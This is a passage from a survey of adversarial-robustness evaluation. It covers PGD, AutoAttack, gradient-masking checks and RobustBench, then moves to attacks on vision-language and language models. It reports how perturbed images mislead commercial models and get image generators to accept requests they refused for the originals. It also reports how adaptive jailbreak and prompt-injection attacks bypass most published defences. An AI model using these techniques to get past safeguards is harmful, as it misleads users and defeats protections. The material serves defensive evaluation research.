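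The result of a PGD attack depends on the step size and the number of steps. A simple check is to double the number of steps. If robust accuracy falls, the attack had not converged. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level each, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, though the attack on one defence took a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and his co-authors see no point in limiting an attack to fewer steps, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

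Convergence is only a first check, because an attack can also stop improving when it is stuck. If every gradient rounds to zero, as in the early tests of distilled networks, the attack makes no more progress in 10,000 steps than in ten.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tried to remove the need for hand-tuning with AutoAttack, which they introduced in 2020 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks whose settings never change:

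- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points (steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a run of 100). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) uses the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
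- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the true class and a chosen wrong class as flat, and moves towards it.
- Square Attack, described in the section on randomisation, needs no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries.

If $y$ is the true class, $t$ is the target class and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest logit, the DLR loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

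For logits of 10, 8, 4 and 2, with the true class first and the target second, this gives −2/7. Multiplying all the logits by 100 still gives −2/7, so enlarging the logits cannot hide the gradients the way it did in distilled networks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, but from 66.9% to 26.93% for another network.

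The table shows how often each attack alone beat the published figure, and the largest gap on any network between that attack and the best single attack.

| Attack | Networks on which it beat the published figure | Largest shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 45 of 49 | 12 |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 |

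The shortfalls explain why AutoAttack needs several attacks. On one network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy and the DLR version left 0%.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Its four attacks were chosen before the defence existed, so they cannot exploit a weakness peculiar to it. For k-Winners-Take-All, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, but the adaptive attack by Tramèr's team left 0.16% (possibly on a different copy of the network). Designers can also unintentionally overfit their defences to a fixed test.

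### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each would be impossible if every attack found the worst perturbation available to it.

1. One-step attacks beat iterative attacks. An iterative attack can reproduce the one-step attack and then improve on it. If it does worse, its search is probably stuck in a poor solution.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can always run the black-box attack too. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy and the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack left 32.34%.
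3. Unbounded attacks do not always succeed. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can turn a cat into a real photograph of a dog. On MNIST, the median $L_2$ distance from a digit to the nearest image of another class is less than 9, so half of the images cannot be robust beyond that.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a gradient that cannot beat 100,000 random guesses is giving very poor directions.
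5. A larger budget does not increase the attack's success. Every image allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, so success cannot truly fall, and it should rise clearly as the budget grows.

These signs show that the attack is bad, but the defence may still be sound. For example, someone who runs PGD with badly chosen step sizes on a robust network might see several of them. Nobody should trust the measured accuracy until the cause is clear.

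The absence of these signs is weaker evidence, and Athalye and colleagues warned that they might not cover every case of masking. Even so, many later papers treated the five checks as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, gave a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) replaces a weight or internal output $v$ with

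$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha \eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and the network learns the scale $\alpha$ during training. According to the paper that introduced it, PNI shows none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks at 4/255 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without PNI. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD, using both ordinary gradients and gradients averaged over 25 draws of the noise (EOT). The table gives accuracy for the network without PNI and two of the PNI versions.

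| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | Not needed |
| PNI, one noise scale per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| PNI, one noise scale per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

With one scale per layer, the noise seemed to increase robustness by almost ten points but actually reduced it by more than six. The same reversal occurred in all sixteen PNI networks that Popovic and colleagues tested, including six based on a transformer. Judging by the higher clean accuracy, the noise may also have weakened the attack used in training, but they did not test this.

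They relied on the claim by PNI's inventors that it passes the five checks, and did not report rerunning the checks on their own networks. Their results agree with that claim on one point, since PGD was stronger than the one-step attack throughout. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, but concede that some masking could still go unnoticed.

### An attack designed for the defence

Next comes the adaptive attack, which Carlini and his co-authors consider the most important part of a paper on a defence. The designer has to ask why existing attacks might fail on this system and what would get around the obstacle. The attack must have access to the whole system, including any filter or detector, and its loss must measure success against all of it. Some experiments help to locate an obstacle:

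- Fix a randomised defence to a single draw. If the attack still fails, randomness is not what stops it, and the attack probably contains an error. Once it works, restore the randomness gradually and watch how much the success rate falls.
- Remove the component that is supposed to provide the robustness and keep everything else. If the network still looks robust, some other part of the system is obstructing the attack.
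- If a layer has no usable derivative, put the same layer into an undefended network and confirm that the attack can break it, with BPDA if necessary.
- Make high-confidence adversarial examples on a similar network and transfer them. The undefended version of the same network is a good source, as is an adversarially trained one.
- Try an attack that sees only the predicted label. It will need many more queries, but it is harder for a defence to obstruct by accident.

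The test should not rely on several minor variants of PGD or on the attack used in training, even if that attack was the strongest available.

A defender can also ask an AI agent to look for an attack before publication, as in *AutoAdvExBench*, but the agent's failure to find one would be little evidence that the defence is robust.

### Testing the attack

An attack designed for one defence may simply not work, and the result then looks exactly like robustness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to tell the difference. Their binarisation test plants an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defended network and checks whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

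1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random images very close to the original, and others at the edge of the budget.
3. Train a new last layer to output "inner" for the original and the close images, and "edge" for the others. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, within the same budget.

Every edge image is now an adversarial example, because it is within the perturbation budget and gets a different label from the original. An attack that finds none of them is too weak to support a claim that the real network is robust.

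For example, the one-number classifier from the section on gradient masking rounds its input to the nearest 0.1. Suppose the input is 0.52 and the budget is 0.1. Inputs from 0.50 to 0.54 all round to 0.5, while an edge input of 0.62 rounds to 0.6, so the new last layer can separate them. Any input from 0.55 to 0.62 is then an adversarial example. An attack that starts at 0.52 and follows the gradient never moves, so it fails the test. With BPDA, the attack moves up to 0.55 and passes.

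This toy version is too easy because the adversarial examples take up 35% of the allowed range, so ten random guesses would find one about 99% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. Passing is informative only if the attack does much better than the random search. The evaluator can make the test harder by using more inner images or fewer edge images.

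Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted examples. In the inverted one, the detector rejects them, and the attack has to find an image that gets rejected. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, with a pass mark of 95%. The original attacks on eleven of them failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the network itself kept changing. With this fixed and the number of attack steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted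 example, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other newly broken defence was a detector that the original attack did not account for. Its robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the label the network had predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot detect this flaw because the modified network labels every original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team could not make the test harder.

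The test detected eleven of the thirteen flawed evaluations, which is a good rate, but no sound evaluations were included, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the test raises false alarms. The team also tested the improved attacks that had broken the defences, and four of those failed the test too. A failed test is therefore a reason to look for a stronger attack, but it does not show how far the measured accuracy is from the true accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

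In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) monitored the attack for six symptoms of failure, each with a likely cause and a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | A layer without a usable derivative, or numerical instability | BPDA |
| The loss jumps when the image changes very slightly | Randomness or a very uneven loss | EOT |
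| The attack finds an adversarial example but returns another image | A programming error | Return the best image found |
| The loss is still improving at the end | Too few steps, or steps that are too small | More or larger steps |
| The attack fools a stand-in but not the real defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | A better stand-in or loss |
| The attack fails with an unlimited budget | The search is stuck in a flat region | A different loss |

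The third symptom comes from a mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. The code returned the image from the last step, even if an image from an earlier step had fooled the network. In the original attack on k-Winners-Take-All, this discarded successful attacks on 23% of the images.

They tested the indicators on seven defences, most of them chosen because other researchers had shown the original evaluations to be wrong. Each of the seven original attacks triggered at least one indicator. Repairing the attacks cut robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%, measured on 100 images per defence. Two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered none of the indicators, but two are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms.

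The last symptom may often be a false alarm. Pintor and colleagues also attacked six newer networks, most from RobustBench, with both forms of Auto-PGD. For every network, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack that gets stuck far from the original image could still work well at 8/255, and they did not report a stronger attack that lowered these networks' accuracy.

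The indicators help identify what to repair but apply only to gradient-based attacks, while the binarisation test works with any attack but does not show the cause of a failure.

### Counting image by image

Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on ten images, all of which the network classifies correctly without an attack. Attack A fools the network on images 1 to 5, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 8. A table with one row per attack would show 50% robust accuracy for each. But an attacker can try both on every image and keep whichever works. Together, the attacks fool the network on images 1 to 8, so the correct robust accuracy is 20%.

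Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy under a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ is then

$$\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a(x)) \qquad \text{and not} \qquad \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}} \, f(a(x))$$

Averaging over attacks is worse still. If the evaluator adds an attack C that never succeeds, the average robust accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, although the network has not changed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) recounts Carlini's criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting this kind of average.

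The image-by-image count often gives an accuracy close to that under the best single attack. In the AutoAttack results for k-Winners-Take-All, the best single attack reduces accuracy to 20.44%, and the image-by-image count gives 18.50%. Counting this way also makes defences easier to compare. If two defences are tested under the same threat model, their combined scores can show which is more robust even when each does better against a different attack.

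A randomised defence needs more care, because an attack may succeed once by chance. For these defences, Croce and Hein ran the classifier five times and, for each image, used the attack that did better on average.

### Releasing the defence, and RobustBench

The last step is to let other people try to break the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends releasing the source code, the exact weights used in the evaluation, and a one-line command that runs the complete defence on an image. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined the ICLR defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Evaluators should also release their attacks and every setting they used.

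RobustBench goes further, because Croce and colleagues run the standard test, AutoAttack, on each submitted network themselves instead of leaving it to the inventors. If any other attack finds a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard shows that figure in a separate column, as it does for MeanSparse. According to Pintor and colleagues, the software also flags an evaluation as potentially unreliable when Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks. This automates the check for the second warning sign, but it will miss any masking that also defeats Square Attack.

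The leaderboard accepts only networks that meet three conditions, which exclude designs that tend to stop standard attacks without adding real robustness:

- The gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general. Rounding the input breaks this rule. An evaluator would need BPDA or a black-box attack, and BPDA is hard to standardise because the stand-in depends on the defence.
- The network must give the same output every time. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and EOT does not always solve this. Robust accuracy also has a different meaning when the label can change between runs.
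- The network must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and attacks usually need losses designed by hand.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks defences against several kinds of perturbation, including colour shifts and small movements of pixels, adopted the same restrictions.

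Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard, and they plan to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded designs. They chose to cover fewer defences so that the scores would be trustworthy rather than inflated. The rules exclude random padding, thermometer encoding and DiffPure however robust they might be, so a defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against it. Anyone judging an excluded defence has to rely on adaptive attacks, preferably run by someone other than its inventors.

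## Does the same pattern appear in language and vision-language models?

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, and many answer in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. A neural network still processes the image's pixel values, so an attacker can compute gradients with respect to the pixels, as with an image classifier.

Most research on defences uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, each of which outputs a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on 400 million captioned images taught it to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph $x$, the user writes a caption $t_i$ for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the one with the highest cosine similarity:

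$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(t_i)}{\|f(x)\| \, \|g(t_i)\|}$$

These similarities serve as logits, so PGD works as before. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, report that CLIP's accuracy on a set of pet photographs falls from 87.4% to 1.0% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one brightness level.

An attacker can also ignore the captions and alter the image so that its embedding moves towards that of a different picture. A model that relies on a similar embedding will then tend to describe the other picture.

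### Attacks on commercial models

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested adversarial images on six production models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.2, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They had no access to the weights, so they made the images on public CLIP encoders, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and relied on the attacks transferring to the production models. They chose old, basic methods to establish a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

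The title refers to the effect on users, who see one picture while the model answers as if it had been shown another. The answer is false, but it has the credibility that users give the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the model doesn't detect a harmful request. The table gives the range of results across the models in each test. Some tests used the companies' image generators.

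| Test | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 photographs of historical events | The model calls the event fake | 37.5–100% |
| 90 pairings of ten public figures | The model fails to name the right person | 84.4–95.6% |
| The same 90 pairings | The model names the person the attacker chose | 22.2–54.4% |
| 100 altered versions of explicit pictures | An image generator accepts a request it had refused for the originals | 82–94% |
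| 100 altered pictures of public figures | Gemini's image generator accepts a request it had refused for the originals | 86% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate in the first row. The paper states that every other model was fooled most of the time, but Qwen was fooled on 19 of 40 queries (47.5%). Claude and GPT are missing from the second and third rows because they decline to identify people.

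Zhang and colleagues picked suitable images by hand, so the rates do not apply to arbitrary photographs. But a real attacker could try several versions privately and publish only one that works.

The result in the third row is surprising because targeted adversarial examples have usually transferred badly. It depends heavily on the perturbation budget, and targeted success was near zero at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the perturbations carry recognisable traces of the target. When they optimised random noise towards a sentence about a celebrity smoking, a figure resembling the celebrity appeared, along with fragments of words from the sentence. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer because models learn the same features from the data.

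The attack has limits. Prominent text in an image often gives the model the right answer, so pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255. At that budget, five of the six models said an acne drug that causes birth defects was safe to take during pregnancy. The perturbations are also sometimes visible. When the researchers showed three of the models an original portrait beside its altered version, the models took them for different people but could identify the altered one. A detector might be able to use this ability, but nobody had tested one against an attacker trying to hide the manipulation.

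### Defences for CLIP

Some defenders retrain CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples. TeCoA does this with labelled images, while FARE trains the encoder to keep the embedding of a perturbed image close to the original embedding. Other methods adjust the model's prompts for each incoming image. Still others, including TTC and COLA, leave the model unchanged and alter the image or its embedding. The table shows some of the results Fu and Zhang compiled, all for ten-step PGD at 1/255.

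| Method | Pets, clean | Pets, attacked | Food, clean | Food, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.9% | 0.7% |
| TeCoA | 62.1% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 13.9% |
| FARE | 79.4% | 31.1% | 55.3% | 11.7% |
| TTC | 83.4% | 57.9% | 82.2% | 57.8% |
| COLA | 87.9% | 77.2% | 84.5% | 63.8% |

On these figures, the methods that need no training are more accurate and more robust than adversarial training. Adaptive attacks eventually reversed that ranking for image classifiers, so trusting it here without similar tests would be unwise.

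TTC shows what such a test would have to deal with. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that small random noise $n$ moves the embedding of a PGD image unusually little. They measure the relative shift

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

and use it as follows:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as normal and classify it with only the noise added.
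3. Otherwise, run two steps of PGD that push the embedding as far as possible from its current position, within a budget of 4/255.
4. Add a weighted average of the perturbations from these steps to the image and classify the result.

The third step is a counterattack on the attacker's image, in the hope that moving away from a bad embedding leads back to a good one. Xing and colleagues set out to stop attacks that maximise CLIP's own classification loss, which does not include these steps. An attacker who knew about the steps could look for a mislabelled image with $\tau$ above 0.2, so that the counterattack never starts, or compute gradients through the whole procedure.

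A small $\tau$ is also probably not typical of adversarial examples in general. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found the opposite, with adversarial images more sensitive to noise than clean ones. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor to TTC, also describes the clean images as the stable ones. Yet its formula, like TTC's, gives the most stable images the strongest counterattack.

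Both teams mention that adaptive attacks have defeated earlier test-time defences, but no one seems to have independently tested the CLIP defences this way. The closest test is a comparison in *TTP* (2025), which proposes a rival defence. A stronger attack left TTC with an average accuracy of 6.8%, mainly because TTC failed to detect many of the adversarial images.

Claims of robustness keep growing. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 58.42% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.15% for plain CLIP, and a six-point gain in clean accuracy. According to *AGC* (2026), PGD is the standard test in this area, whereas for image classifiers it is only the starting point. Even if the figures at a perturbation budget of 1/255 are right, they are little evidence of robustness to the attacks on commercial models, which used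 eight times that budget.

### Why language models are harder to test

For an image classifier, a claim of robustness covers every image within the budget. The closest equivalent for a language model $M$ would be

$$h(M(p)) = 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } p$$

where $h$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why almost every part of this is a problem.

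There is no natural limit on how far an attacker can change the prompt $p$, because a harmful response is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. An image attack has to stay near the original image, since replacing a cat with a dog doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake. Two of the warning signs of masked gradients from the previous section depend on enlarging or removing the budget, so they have no obvious counterpart for prompts. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless for an image classifier because anyone can train one to be wrong.

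Text is also discrete. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The attacker has to swap one whole token for another, and a gradient predicts the effect of such a swap poorly. This makes the search harder than it is for images, even though there are far fewer possibilities. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, compared with about $10^{3780}$ images within the usual budget of a CIFAR-10 picture.

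Automated attacks on language models are weak, so their failure is poor evidence that a defence works. People often do better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a selected set of cases, where automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human participants 100%. The human figure counts the participants collectively, in a competition with over 500, so it doesn't mean that a typical person beats the software. A thorough test therefore needs skilled people as well as code, which makes it expensive and difficult to repeat.

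Specifying $h$ is also difficult because nobody has a formal definition of harm. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the responses, but such judges make mistakes, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack can also fool the judge itself. A defence that filters responses with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful responses as the judge. Even a perfect judge would leave odd cases, such as when a user asks the model to repeat a harmful sentence the user has just typed.

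A model that refuses everything satisfies the formula, so the evaluator also has to measure usefulness. Clean accuracy does this for a classifier, but there is no single equivalent for a general-purpose assistant. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

### Adaptive tests since 2025

Most defences for language models are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content, or prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

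Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defences to cover different ideas, as with the 13 image defences from 2020, so the result is not an estimate for all defences. The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, or general-purpose search with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how defences for image classifiers were tested a decade ago. They checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the automated judge.

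In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate websites for a user. Adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average against ten defences for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% of the time against eleven defences for agents that also read a page's code.

These averages need careful interpretation because fixed attacks succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences hardly lowered those rates. The adaptive attacks made a large difference only against the few defences that had seemed to work. Against SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious screenshots, success rose from 24.3% to 78.3% for the first kind of agent and from 15.9% to 80.6% for the second. The attacks were developed on a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, but they also worked on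 two others, the larger of which had 30 billion.

The same team retrained one detector on the benchmark's attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell to 0%. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other. The 0% also appears to have been measured on the benchmark's fixed pages, so an attacker who adapts to the detector might still succeed.

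### Robust models or robust systems?

The earlier lesson that fixed attacks alone are not an adequate test of a defence may also apply to language and vision-language models. Adaptive tests of language-model and web-agent defences support this directly. The support is weaker for CLIP defences, because it rests on an analogy and on one comparison in a paper proposing a rival defence.

These tests may instead measure the wrong thing. A deployed system can monitor its users, ban accounts and limit what an agent may do, so an attack that fools the model may achieve little. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly argued for borrowing from systems security, where practitioners already deal with subtle bugs and programs that are hard to interpret.

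Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with unlimited attempts is certain to succeed eventually if there are no bans. With bans, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 10\%$$

With ten accounts it is back up to 63%. Bans therefore help if new accounts are expensive and the attacker has to practise on the monitored system. Often the attacker can practise elsewhere. In the work on authority laundering, Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test images through a model's API or on a private account before using them in public.

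Limits on an agent's permissions don't depend on detecting an attack. In the web-agent benchmark, an attack that leads to a fake sign-in page counts as successful if the agent types anything there. An agent without the user's password could fail that test without giving away anything of value. The benchmark also includes DeAction, which checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. With DeAction in place, adaptive attacks on the agents that read page code succeeded only 43.3% of the time when the attacker wanted the agent to grant a permission. But DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with those agents.

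So the argument for the second reading is sound, but rather little measurement supports it. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences have protected users from harmful content. They object that outsiders can no longer test these systems rigorously as they become more complicated and secretive, and that past attempts to keep researchers from examining security systems have led to serious breaches.
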